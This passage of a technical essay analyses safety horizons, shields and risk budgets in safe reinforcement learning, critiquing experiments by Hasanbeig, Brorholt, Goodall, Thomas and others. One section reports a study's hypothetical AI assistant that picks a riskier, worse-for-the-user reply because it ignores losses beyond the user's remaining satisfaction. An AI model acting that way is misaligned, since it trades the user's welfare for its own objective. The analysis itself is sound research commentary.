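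With γ_E = 0, each visit multiplies *E* by 1 − α, so the agent can recover the ordinary visit count by taking a logarithm. With a larger γ_E, *E* falls more slowly while the states that follow are unfamiliar. Choshen and colleagues tested this on an action that leads to *k* branches and found that it took about *k* visits, one for each branch, to add one to the generalised count.

On a longer test task, the agents using E-values were the first to reach a low error, while several agents using ordinary counts failed to converge. These results show that a local count can greatly overstate how well an agent knows what follows an action. They don't show that E-values would make a good basis for a safety horizon, because Choshen and colleagues wanted faster exploration, not safety.

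The cautious agent already stores a visit count for every state, so it could correct for this more simply by basing its horizon on the least-visited state within reach. That would keep it looking further ahead at the doorway. The current method offers some protection once the robot has entered the room, because the horizon there starts again at the full observation radius, but the longer lookahead helps only if the robot can still get out.

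#### Accidents that have not happened yet

A large number of trials of the right action can also be misleading when accidents are rare. If an action goes wrong with probability π, the chance of seeing no accident in *n* independent trials is (1 − π)^*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper about small medical studies, turns this into an upper limit on the risk. At 95% confidence the limit is

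$$\pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For fifty trials it is 5.8%. Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut, 3/*n*, which gives 6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the shortcut and warns that a side effect may be real even if no patient in a trial had it.

| Trials without an accident | Upper limit on the risk (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
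| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent divides fifty visits equally among five actions, it tries each one only ten times, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a 26% risk per action. The cautious agent's point estimate of the risk would be zero in every row of the table.

A longer lookahead would not improve that estimate. But its wider buffer gives the agent some protection against slips it has never seen, as the cliff example showed. Under the invented schedule, the agent would reduce this buffer to its minimum after fifty visits. Even if it took the same action on every visit without an accident, the designer could not rule out an accident rate of about one in eighteen. A designer could lower that limit to 1% by waiting for 300 accident-free trials of each action in each cell. In a grid with 400 cells and five actions, this would take at least 600,000 steps, and the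 agent could not complete the trials for actions that the veto blocks.

### The slippery grid

In 2020, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the robot in the slippery grid-world started in the bottom-left corner and had to reach a target by crossing a bridge with unsafe cells on both sides. As before, the observation radius was 2 and the critical probability was 0.82. They compared the complete method with Q-learning without safe padding over 500 episodes.

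| | Without safe padding | With safe padding |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes ending in an unsafe state | 36.48% | 0% |
| Episodes completing the task | 63.52% | 100% |
| Episodes until learning converged | 500 | 170 |

The padding thus seems to have made learning both safer and faster. Learning may have been faster because a robot that stays safe can reach the target and begin passing the reward back through its Q-values, while the robot learns nothing about the far side of the bridge from an episode that ends in a fall. However, episodes may differ in length, and a cautious robot that wanders for a long time before reaching the target gathers much more experience in one episode than a robot that falls early. The padding may therefore have reduced the total number of steps less than it reduced the number of episodes, or not at all.

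The percentages can't come from single runs, because 36.48% of 500 episodes is 182.4 episodes. They are presumably averages over several runs, but Hasanbeig and colleagues don't report how many runs they did or how much the results varied.

The absence of falls is harder to explain. Hasanbeig and colleagues say the crossing carries a high risk of slipping into an unsafe state. If a slip is equally likely to leave the robot in any of five cells (its own and the four around it), each step taken beside one unsafe cell carries a 3% chance of slipping into it. If every crossing included just one such step, the chance of 500 crossings without a fall would be less than one in a million.

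The printed risk formula has a similar problem. On a bridge one or two cells wide, the worst next choice is always to step off the side, so *U*₁ is greater than 0.85 for every move from one bridge cell to the next. With a critical probability of 0.82, the robot would not cross even at its shortest horizon. On a bridge three cells wide, moving along the middle has a *U*₁ of only about 0.05. Either the bridge was at least three cells wide, which would make the crossing much less dangerous than described, or the simulation differed from the published method.

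The settings also favoured the method. Hasanbeig and colleagues write that they deliberately chose a critical probability close to the 0.85 chance that a move succeeds, and a radius close to the size of the gap at the bridge. The result therefore shows how the agent performs when its designers know the map and the odds in advance.

The experiment is a weak test of the shrinking horizon itself. A radius of 2 allows only two horizons, so in each cell the horizon changed at most once, from 2 to 1. Hasanbeig and colleagues don't report when this happened. They also didn't run the method with the horizon fixed at either value, or with κ changing while the horizon stayed the same. They compared an agent that had the veto, the limit on the number of actions, the risk penalty and the shrinking horizon with an agent that had none of them. A robot that always looked two steps ahead, or always one,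 might have done just as well.

They also published maps of the cells the robot visited at different times, as evidence that the padding grows while keeping the robot away from danger. The visited area should grow under this method, but it could also grow with a fixed horizon and a rising κ, or through ordinary learning as the robot discovers where the target is.

### Pacman and the 80,000 episodes

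The second test was a version of Pacman with four ghosts and two pieces of food. Pacman had to eat both pieces, in either order, without being caught. Each ghost chased him with probability 0.9 and otherwise moved at random, and Hasanbeig and colleagues chose a starting position from which he was likely to be caught. Every combination of positions was a separate state, so there were more than 80,000 states.

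Over 20,000 episodes, the ghosts caught Pacman in 52.69% of games without the padding and in 10.77% with it. He won the rest. With the padding, he could escape the ghosts from the start of training, though he took longer routes to win. That is a large drop in losses, and the game is a harder test than the grid because the ghosts move. But the padding didn't keep him safe throughout training, since he still lost 2,154 games with it.

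We may also learn little about short horizons from this game. With 80,000 states, a million steps would give an average of 12.5 visits per state. Some states, such as those near the start, would get far more visits and many others hardly any. Unless the schedule was very fast, the agent probably spent much of its training with the horizon at or near its maximum. Hasanbeig and colleagues don't give the radius or the schedule for this test, so we can't tell how often the agent looked only one step ahead.

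Hasanbeig and colleagues report that without the padding it took 80,000 episodes "to score the very first win", but their table shows the agent without padding winning 47.31% of 20,000 games, or about 9,460. These results contradict each other if they come from the same training run, because that many wins in 20,000 games would put the first win well before episode 80,000.

Hasanbeig's thesis repeats both figures without comment, but an earlier chapter suggests where the 80,000 came from. There he trained an agent on the same game with the same kind of task formula and no safe padding. It found a stable winning policy after almost 80,000 episodes, while standard Q-learning with a simple reward for winning never won. The later claim about the first win may therefore refer to the first stable policy. This guess would reconcile the numbers, because an agent could easily win almost half of its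 early games and still need another 60,000 to settle on a reliable strategy. The percentages are a better basis for comparison than the claim about the first win, because they describe the same number of episodes with and without the padding.

### When safety costs reward

Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the veto should not normally harm the final policy, because the best policy would never take a critically unsafe action. They give one exception, a slippery grid with two ways of reaching the target. They trained agents on it with and without the padding and showed the resulting value functions side by side to illustrate that a fixed critical probability can change the agent's final policy. They gave no success rates for this grid.

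The conflict can arise when a dangerous route is shorter than a safe one. Suppose the dangerous route reaches the target in ten steps but the robot survives it only 70% of the time, while the safe route takes twenty steps. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the dangerous route is worth 0.7 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.27, and the safe one is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so Q-learning would choose the dangerous route. If the veto blocks it, the robot loses about half the expected discounted reward but completes its task every time instead of 70% of the time.

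Here the padding lowers the score that Q-learning maximises but improves what the designer presumably cares about. Without the safe route, the veto would stop the robot from completing its task unless more visits lowered the estimated risk below the critical probability, through better estimates or a shorter horizon. An action still above that threshold at a horizon of one, with accurate estimates, would stay forbidden no matter how long the robot trained.

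## What a shorter horizon does to risk-taking

When the cautious agent shortens its horizon, its estimate of an action's danger falls or stays the same, even if it has learned nothing since its last estimate. This follows from the definition of *n*-step risk, and it is how the schedule of Hasanbeig and colleagues makes the agent bolder.

### Why the estimate cannot rise

Suppose that the transition model is fixed, and so is the rule by which the agent will choose its later actions. Let $E_n$ be the event that the agent enters an unsafe state within *n* steps. An agent that has entered an unsafe state within two steps has also entered one within three. In general $E_n$ is part of $E_{n+1}$, so

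$$P(E_{n+1})=P(E_n)+P(\text{first entry at step } n+1)\;\ge\;P(E_n)$$

Dropping the last step of the lookahead therefore removes exactly those accidents that would first happen on that step.

The argument is slightly longer for the cautious agent, which assumes the worst later actions, because the worst actions over three steps may differ from the worst over two. Let π be the worst rule over *n* steps. By the inequality above, π is at least as dangerous over *n* + 1 steps, and the worst rule over *n* + 1 steps is at least as dangerous as π. The result also holds for an agent that assumes the safest later actions. The safest rule over *n* + 1 steps is no more dangerous over the first *n* steps, and the safest rule over *n* steps is at least as safe over those same steps.

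*U_H* is the (*H* + 1)-step risk under the worst later actions, so it cannot rise as *H* shrinks. The critical probability doesn't change, so every action that passes the veto at one horizon also passes at a shorter one, and some actions vetoed at the longer horizon may pass too.

Shortening the horizon can still remove an action from the agent's choices, because the agent considers only the κ safest actions. Beside the cliff, for example, "stay" and "away" become tied for the lowest estimated risk when *H* falls to 1. If κ is still 1, the tie-break may select "stay", and the agent can then no longer step away.

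The proof also assumes that the model stays fixed, but the real agent updates it on every visit. If the agent slips more often than it expected, the new data raise its estimate of the risk while the shorter horizon lowers it. The horizon will shrink on schedule whether or not this happens.

### How far the estimate falls

In the cliff example, where the agent slips one time in ten, shortening the horizon from 2 to 1 cuts the estimated risk of staying in cell 2 from 1 to 0.1. With a critical probability of 0.82, the action is now allowed. The shorter calculation leaves out the third step, when an agent walking straight to the edge would fall off.

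The risk falls much less if the agent assumes it will choose the safest actions afterwards, which here means stepping away from the cliff. The table gives the risk of choosing "stay" in cell 2 under both assumptions.

| Steps covered, including "stay" | Worst later actions | Safest later actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.019 |

If the agent's later actions are the safest available, it can fall within two steps only by slipping twice in a row, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A third step adds the case where it successfully stays put and then slips twice, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Even an unlimited horizon would raise the total to only about 0.022, because an agent that keeps stepping away soon moves far from the edge.

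Most of the extra risk-taking at *H* = 1 therefore comes from the worst-case assumption. Each step the agent drops from the lookahead removes one assumed bad choice from the calculation. If the calculation used the safest later actions instead, the agent could stay in cell 2 at any horizon with a critical probability of 0.82.

If the threshold is low enough, the horizon can still determine whether the agent may stay. Mitta and colleagues cap risk at 1%, allowing risks of exactly 1%. Under that cap, an agent that knew the probabilities beside this cliff could stay there after checking two steps ahead, but not after checking three.

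### Whether the horizon is a threshold in disguise

Raising the critical probability would also make the agent bolder, and in some environments it would have the same effect as shortening the horizon. Suppose each action commits the agent to a constant chance *q* of an accident at every step, whatever it does later. The *n*-step risk is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which ranks the actions in the same order at every horizon. A critical probability of 0.33 over three steps allows the same actions as one of 1 − 0.67^(2/3), or about 0.23, over two. Lengthening the horizon from two steps to three would therefore have the same effect as lowering the two-step critical probability from 0.33 to 0.23.

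Mitta and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in 2023, when they compared two horizons in a small version of Pacman. A single ghost moved toward Pacman's next position 90% of the time and at random otherwise, and Pacman had to eat two pieces of food. Both agents could see three steps away, started with no useful knowledge of the transition probabilities and accepted risks of up to 0.33. One estimated risk over two steps and the other over three.

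| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 77 | 68 |
| Successes | 234 | 207 |
| Total episodes | 311 | 275 |

The agent with the longer horizon failed nine fewer times, but it played 36 fewer episodes. Mitta and colleagues stopped each run once more than 75% of its episodes had been successful, so both agents had to finish with a failure rate just under 25%. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each agent passed 75% success, and can't show which would have failed less often over the same number of episodes. With only one agent at each horizon, the difference in speed may also be due to chance.

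Mitta and colleagues thought the longer horizon had probably helped Pacman leave risky situations earlier, before the ghost could trap him. But they added that it may simply have raised all risk estimates and so worked like a lower limit on acceptable risk. A run with a two-step horizon and a lower limit could have helped distinguish these explanations, but they kept the limit at 0.33 in all Pacman runs.

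The cliff example shows that the horizon and the critical probability are not interchangeable in general. At *H* = 2, "stay" and "toward" both have an estimated risk of 1, so any critical probability that allows one action also allows the other. At *H* = 1, the estimates are 0.1 for "stay" and 1 for "toward", and a critical probability between them allows the agent to stay but not to walk toward the edge.

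They differ most over hazards that lie beyond the shorter horizon. Suppose the conveyor belt from the first section takes five steps to carry the robot into the acid. The two-step risk of stepping on is zero, so even a critical probability of 0.001 would allow it. A lookahead that reaches the acid gives the same action a risk of 1, so the robot would refuse it at any threshold. If a move instead has a 5% chance of dropping the robot straight into a pit, every horizon includes that danger, and whether the robot may take the risk depends mainly on the threshold.

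A higher threshold also leaves the agent's risk estimates unchanged. The agent accepts more danger, but it can still use the estimates to rank its actions and to subtract a penalty from their Q-values. A shorter horizon leaves later dangers out of the estimates, so they no longer affect the veto, the ranking or the penalty. In the cliff example, cutting *H* from 2 to 1 reduces the penalty for staying to a tenth of its size.

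### Small risks accepted many times

A limit on the risk of each action is not a limit on the risk of a whole journey. If an agent accepts an independent 1% chance of disaster at each of 100 steps, its chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Each of those steps would pass a one-step check with a limit just above 1%. The check doesn't count the risks the agent has already run.

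Shortening the horizon without lowering the risk threshold allows the agent to accumulate more total risk. Suppose that at the start of every ten-step period, the agent has at most a 1% chance of an accident during that period. Over 100 steps, the total risk is then at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a single check with the same threshold covers all 100 steps, the total risk is at most 1%.

These limits hold only if the check covers what the agent does next. A worst-case estimate covers this if the model is correct, but an estimate based on the safest later actions might not, because the agent may not take those actions. For example, an agent could stay beside the cliff because it would be safe to step away afterwards, then stay again for the same reason.

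At *H* = 1, the veto allows the agent to stay in cell 2 whenever it can and step away only after slipping to cell 1. An agent that does this has about a 60% chance of falling within 100 steps. At *H* = 2, the agent would have to leave cell 2, but it could wait in cell 3. If it did, and stepped away whenever it slipped closer, its chance of falling within 100 steps would be about 10%.

A worst-case estimate gives little protection here because the critical probability of 0.82 is so high. At *H* = 1, each veto check covers two steps and guarantees only that the agent has more than an 18% chance of surviving them. Over ten steps, the guaranteed chance of survival falls to about 0.02%, though the agent will usually do much better.

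The difficulty goes beyond this method. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that a common kind of shield can allow two actions that each look acceptable but together exceed the limit on total risk. They also prove that no shield can always keep total risk within a given limit while leaving every sufficiently safe policy unrestricted.

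In their counterexample, a first move leads to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a fatal action and a harmless one. The limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the states is within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. The shield has information only about the state the agent has reached, so it can't distinguish between these agents. It must either interfere with some agents that are within the limit or let through some that exceed it.

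### Agents trained with short and long lookaheads

Unlike the earlier experiments of Hasanbeig and colleagues, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the horizon. Its Q-learning agents train behind a shield that estimates transition probabilities from the agent's own experience. The shield normally allows an action if some choice of later actions would keep the chance of entering an unsafe state within *h* steps at or below 5%. It thus assumes the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but uses pessimistic estimates of the transition probabilities.

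Brorholt and colleagues tried ten values of *h* between 6 and 200 in five simulated environments and repeated every run 100 times. They calculated how likely each final policy was to produce an unsafe episode. The choice of *h* made a large difference in two of the environments.

In "crossroads", the agent chooses one of two roads at the start and stays on it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that may drag it in, and it can leave early through an exit. The later checkpoints are more dangerous.

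| Lookahead *h* | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 9.57 | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, a shield looking up to 75 steps ahead did no better than no shield at all. At 100 steps the lookahead covered the whole road, and the agent switched to the safe one. Most of the danger presumably comes near the end, beyond the shorter horizons. If the total risk of 40.1% were spread evenly over the 100 steps, each step would carry about 0.5%, and a shield looking only 12 steps ahead would already detect a risk of about 6% and block the road.

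In Gravity, each increase in *h* made the final policy safer but less rewarding, even though the 5% limit never changed. An agent that looked six steps ahead collected about three times as much reward as one that looked 100 steps ahead, but was about twelve times as likely to have an unsafe episode.

A longer horizon made little difference in the other three environments. In one of them, a task about avoiding another aircraft, episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead than that adds nothing. In "antlion", where an ant has to walk around a predator, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 3.1% at *h* = 6 to 4.9% at *h* = 50, and was back at 3.1% by *h* = 200. The rise doesn't contradict the proof, which compares estimates from the same model. A shield with a different horizon leads the agent to different places, where it collects different data and may learn a different policy.

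A 5% risk limit on each decision also didn't keep the share of unsafe episodes below 5%. In the aircraft task, about 8% of episodes were unsafe even when the lookahead covered the entire episode. Brorholt and colleagues explain that their shield doesn't count risk the agent has already taken, so the agent can reach states where no action meets the limit. The shield then allows actions close to the safest available, which it had to do most of the time in the aircraft task.

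This is good evidence that a short lookahead can lead to a riskier policy when danger lies many steps away. But each agent kept the same *h* throughout training, and the figures describe finished policies, not accidents during learning. We still don't know how an agent would fare if it started with a long lookahead and shortened it in familiar states.

Looking further ahead can also backfire if it makes the predictions worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained neural networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid failure for the next *H* steps, and used the predictions to correct its movements. They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground.

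Longer horizons tended to help the robot withstand strong pushes, up to a point. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise, while 50 steps tended to do worse. Ju and colleagues explain that longer predictions are harder to learn and become too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions. The system then corrects the robot too often, which can make it fail more. The proof doesn't rule this out, because they had to train a new predictor for each horizon.

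### Short horizons in planning for reward

A short horizon can also encourage risk when an agent plans for reward, though for a different reason. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have a budget and must stop when it runs out. Such an agent can't lose more than it has, so any loss big enough to use up the budget is equally bad for it. The horizon *T* is the number of rounds over which the agent maximises its expected total reward.

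In one example, an agent starts with $1 and chooses in each round between a certain gain of $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. With one round left, taking the dollar leaves it with $2, while flipping the coin leaves it with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. With three rounds left, flipping first and then playing as well as possible gives an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. With ten rounds left, the agent does better by taking the dollar every time, which leaves it with $11. Flipping first would give it only $10 on average, because half the time it would go broke and miss the other nine rounds.

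If the agent had to pay its debts in full, the coin flip would be worth nothing on average, so the certain dollar would be better at every horizon. The short horizon encourages gambling only because the agent doesn't bear the whole loss.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove a general condition under which an agent with a small budget will choose the action most likely to keep it going for another round:

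$$\hat\beta\;\ge\;\frac{\hat\varepsilon+\overline v-\underline v}{\overline v}$$

Here β̂ is the least by which the safe action raises the probability of surviving the round, and ε̂ is the largest immediate reward the agent could give up by choosing it. The symbols $\overline v$ and $\underline v$ denote the highest and lowest values of the remaining rounds across all possible budgets. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that with more rounds to play, $\overline v$ will usually grow faster than the gap between the two values. The right-hand side then shrinks, so even a small survival advantage is enough. Near the end, an agent with a small budget may instead choose the action with the largest possible gains, however large its possible losses. With a large enough budget, it maximises expected reward.

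They apply this to an AI assistant that expects its user to leave if the user's accumulated satisfaction runs out. Satisfaction is at 10, and the assistant is planning one more reply. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracts 20. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise subtracts 100. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an expected value of 7 against 4.5. But the assistant counts no loss beyond 10, so it calculates values of 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, and gives the detailed one. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice, much as a stricter threshold doesn't help against a hazard beyond the veto horizon.

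The cautious agent's shrinking horizon doesn't create this incentive, because Q-learning estimates rewards without a fixed horizon. But the agent's rewards are never negative and a fall merely ends the episode, so under Q-learning the agent loses only the rewards it would have earned after the fall. If the Q-values start at zero, this estimated loss is close to zero early in training. Only the estimate *U_H* then discourages the agent from taking dangerous actions, and a shorter horizon lowers *U_H*.

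Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models that were current in early 2025. Three were reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given as much time to think as they needed, all three flipped the coin in the three-round game and took the dollar in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they took the dollar in the three-round game too. The two models without a reasoning mode took the dollar in both games.

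This small qualitative test is weaker evidence about horizons than the choices alone suggest. In the printed answer for the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly limited its possible loss to the money it had. In its final comparison for the ten-round game, it counted the full $10 loss. Both choices were correct, but the model may have switched because it calculated the loss differently, not because the horizon was longer.

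## When looking one step ahead is enough

Suppose a three-cell corridor ends in a drop, and its floor carries the robot forward whatever the robot does. The first cell is already a dead end. Entering takes one step and reaching the drop takes three more, so the *n*-step risk of entering is 0 when *n* is 3 or less and 1 when *n* is 4 or more. Even with a perfect model, a check that looks fewer than four steps ahead misses the drop.

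Suppose the cautious agent is at the entrance with a radius of 4, so it can see the drop, and follows the invented schedule from earlier. Its initial model describes the corridor correctly. On the first 20 visits *H* is 4 or 3, so the check covers at least four steps, the estimated risk *U_H* is 1, and the agent refuses to enter. After that *H* falls to 2, the check covers three steps, and the estimated risk drops to 0. The agent may now walk in even though it can still see the drop. It has learned about the entrance from the extra visits, but nothing about the corridor. In the first cell its horizon returns to 4, but by then it can't get out.

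### Scoring the next state by its long-run safety

Looking one step ahead is enough if the agent scores the next state by what can happen from there on, not just by whether that state is unsafe now. The simplest score is a yes or no for whether the state is recoverable. Goodall and colleagues define the recoverable states as those from which some policy avoids every unsafe state forever with probability 1, and compute this set by elimination. They start with all the states that are not unsafe, then remove any state in which every action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set, and repeat the removal until nothing changes.

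In the corridor, the first round removes the third cell, the second round removes the second, and the third round removes the first. The entrance remains if the robot can turn away from it safely. The calculation therefore still looks as far ahead as the corridor is long, but it runs once, for the whole map, before the robot moves.

The agent then allows an action only if every possible next state is recoverable. In a recoverable state, at least one action passes this check, because otherwise the elimination would have removed the state. Any action that passes leads to another recoverable state, where the same argument applies. No recoverable state is unsafe, so an agent that starts in a recoverable state never enters an unsafe one, however long it runs and whichever permitted actions it chooses.

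This argument holds only if the set is exact. The elimination depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so if the model omits even one rare slip, a dead end can remain in the set.

Zero risk is also unattainable in many environments. On the slippery grid of Hasanbeig and colleagues, any move may send the robot into a neighbouring cell. The elimination therefore removes the neighbours of the unsafe cells, then their neighbours, and eventually every cell except perhaps the target, if the episode ends there, so a check against the remaining set would forbid every move.

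Where some risk is unavoidable, the agent needs a number instead. Goodall and colleagues use β\*(*s*), the lowest probability of ever entering an unsafe state from *s* that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta^*(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta^*(s')$$

The one-step score of an action is the average of β\* over the possible next states. In the earlier cliff example, if the line of cells continues indefinitely away from the edge, β\* is 1/9 in cell 1, 1/81 in cell 2 and 1/729 in cell 3. The table compares these one-step scores with the cautious agent's estimates at its shortest horizon.

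| Action from cell 2 | *U*₁ | Long-run score |
|---|---|---|
| Away | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Toward | 1 | 0.111 |

The long-run score separates "stay" from "away", which *U*₁ does not. It also makes "toward" look much less dangerous, because an agent at the edge can still turn back. A critical probability of 0.82 would then allow all three actions, so switching to this score would also require lowering the threshold.

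### Keeping a running budget

Unlike the yes-or-no check, a fixed limit on this score is not sound by itself. The score is calculated as if the agent will take the safest actions later, but the agent can keep putting them off, as it could beside the cliff in the previous section.

Goodall and colleagues fix this with a risk budget that the agent carries from step to step. The budget starts at the total risk the designer will accept, and the agent may take an action only if the action's score does not exceed the current budget. The budget then becomes β\* of the new state plus the difference between the old budget and the action's score.

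With a budget of 5% in cell 2, the agent may stay, since staying scores 2.2%. If it succeeds, its budget falls to about 4.0%. A second success lowers the budget to 3.0% and a third to 2.04%. That is less than 2.2%, so the agent must then step away. If it instead slips to cell 1 on the first attempt, its budget rises to 13.9%, which is enough to step away from the edge but not to stay beside it.

The budget can rise after bad luck, but its average over the possible next states is still exactly 5%. In an unsafe state, β\* is 1, so this rule gives a budget of at least 1. If the average never exceeds 5%, the agent can enter an unsafe state at most 5% of the time. As long as the starting state fits within the budget, the safest action always does too, so the agent never runs out of permitted actions.

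The budget can still block acceptable plans. In the counterexample of Heck and colleagues, the agent could take the fatal action in one of the two states and stay within the 50% limit, but the shield blocks it in both because the budget is 50% in each state. In a more elaborate version of the shield by Goodall and colleagues, the agent divides its budget among the possible next states in advance. It can assign 100% to one state and 0% to the other, which averages 50%. The shield can then permit the plan because the agent has declared it.

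### Which way a short calculation errs

To find β\*, the agent normally starts with rough values and applies the equation repeatedly. If it starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then after *n* rounds it has the *n*-step risk under the safest later actions. Stopping early gives an underestimate, and any dead end more than *n* steps from an unsafe state still has a value of 0.

Goodall and colleagues also compute an upper estimate, starting with 0 in states where a completely safe policy exists and 1 everywhere else. Each round can only lower the estimates, so stopping early leaves them too high, which errs on the side of safety. They stop when the upper and lower estimates are close enough.

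Whether a shorter horizon makes the agent bolder or more cautious therefore depends on the starting labels. Hasanbeig and colleagues begin by labelling every visible safe state as fully safe, so shortening the horizon makes their agent bolder. Suppose the agent instead labelled only known havens as safe, such as a charging dock on level ground, and assumed it would take the safest route back. The trainee pilot's check for a safe landing works this way. A horizon of 5 would limit the agent to places from which it could get back within five steps, while a horizon of 20 would let it roam further. The agent would then become bolder as the horizon grew, and could do more as it learned to predict further ahead.

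### What the Q-function can add

The veto in the 2020 method doesn't cover anything past its last step, so only the Q-function can steer the agent away from later danger. With correct Q-values, a dead end with no reward is worth 0, because the agent earns nothing after the fall, while a path to the target is worth more. An agent with correct Q-values and a reachable target would therefore walk past the corridor's entrance, even at *H* = 1.

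The agent has to learn those values, though, and a fall brings no penalty to learn from. If the Q-values start at 0, then with the learning rate of 0.85 and discount factor of 0.9 from the grid experiment, the update after a fall is

$$0+0.85\,[\,0+0.9\times 0-0\,]=0$$

The robot can fall any number of times without lowering the value of the corridor. It will prefer another action only after it has found the target and passed the reward back to the entrance.

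Positive starting values let the agent learn from falls, but slowly. Suppose every Q-value starts at 1, each corridor cell offers one action, and the value after a fall is 0. The first fall lowers the value of the third cell, the second fall carries the drop back to the second cell, and the third fall carries it to the first. The agent's value for entering the corridor doesn't drop until the fourth trip, as it enters.

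The printed algorithm would do worse. It ends the episode after a fall but still uses the Q-values of the state where the robot landed. These keep their starting values because the robot never acts there. If they start at 1, entering the corridor would eventually be worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, compared with 0.135 for a step toward the target in the earlier twenty-step example. Programmers normally set the value to 0 after an episode ends, which would avoid this.

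The accuracy of the Q-values at the entrance depends on the values further along the corridor, which the robot can improve only by going in, so visiting the entrance many times does not make its Q-values accurate. The convergence proof requires unlimited trials, and here the robot would fall an unlimited number of times during them.

The learning rate adds another error that more training does not remove. Hasanbeig and colleagues set it to 0.85 and mention no reduction over time, although convergence in a random environment generally requires one. At that setting, the latest outcome makes up 85% of the estimate. If an action leads to a dead end 10% of the time and otherwise to a state that makes it worth 0.5, its correct value is 0.45. After two good outcomes in a row, which happens 81% of the time, the estimate is at least 0.489 and barely reflects the risk of a dead end. Right after a bad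 outcome, it is at most 0.075.

### Making the value function carry the danger

A designer can make a value function reflect dead ends more reliably by adding a penalty for unsafe states. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large that penalty must be. In their example, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time is already in a dead end, even though it hasn't hit anyone. They call such states irrecoverable and assume that whatever the agent does from there, an accident follows within *H*\* steps.

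For the car, *H*\* is limited by the time it needs to brake to a standstill. If it is travelling at 15 metres per second and can slow by 6 metres per second each second, it stops in 2.5 seconds, which is 25 steps at ten decisions a second. At twice the speed it needs 50 steps. This horizon depends on the car's speed, and driving the same road more often does not change it.

Thomas and colleagues treat an unsafe state as permanent, with a reward of −*C* at every later step. They then compare the best that can happen after an unsafe action with the worst that can happen after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent might collect the highest reward, $r_{max}$, until the accident and then −*C* forever. After a safe action, it can always earn at least the lowest reward, $r_{min}$, forever. The safe action has the higher value whenever

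$$C>\frac{r_{max}-r_{min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 if *H*\* is 10, 1.7 if it is 100 and 151 if it is 500. It must grow with *H*\* because discounting reduces the weight of a penalty that comes later. The proof seems to count one step too few, since the agent needs one step to enter the irrecoverable state before the *H*\* steps begin. Using *H*\* + 1 corrects this and raises the first threshold to about 0.12.

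In Hasanbeig and colleagues' method, the lowest reward is 0 and a fall brings no penalty, which amounts to *C* = 0 and never satisfies the inequality. Even with perfect Q-values, their agent has no reason to prefer a safe action to a fatal one when both earn nothing.

Thomas and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an agent with an imperfect model. The model gives a set of possible next states, which must always include the true one, and the agent computes its values by assuming the worst state in the set. If some action has a value of at least $r_{min}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from earning the lowest reward forever, then the action with the highest value is safe. In unfamiliar places the set has to be large, so probably no action will reach that value and the guarantee will not apply. The guarantee therefore becomes more useful as the agent learns, without any change in the horizon.

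The theory covers deterministic environments. An appendix outlines an extension to random ones, where an action counts as irrecoverable if its lowest achievable risk is at least *p*. Such an action must lead to an accident within *H* steps with probability at least *q*. The penalty formula works only if *q*γ^*H* is greater than *p*, which requires *q* to be greater than *p*, but Thomas and colleagues state that it cannot be. The extension could work only with a clear gap in risk between safe and irrecoverable actions, which would let *q* exceed *p*.

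Thomas and colleagues trained four simulated robots to run without falling over or, in one robot's case, hitting its head. They trained the value function and the policy on 10-step predictions, which worked slightly better than 5-step ones. The robots had far fewer accidents than those trained with several model-free methods, and earned similar or better reward. But the experiments departed from the theory, because Thomas and colleagues didn't know *H*\* and averaged over several models instead of assuming the worst case. Assuming the worst case seemed to make the robots explore too little.

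### Shields with horizons of 5 and 15

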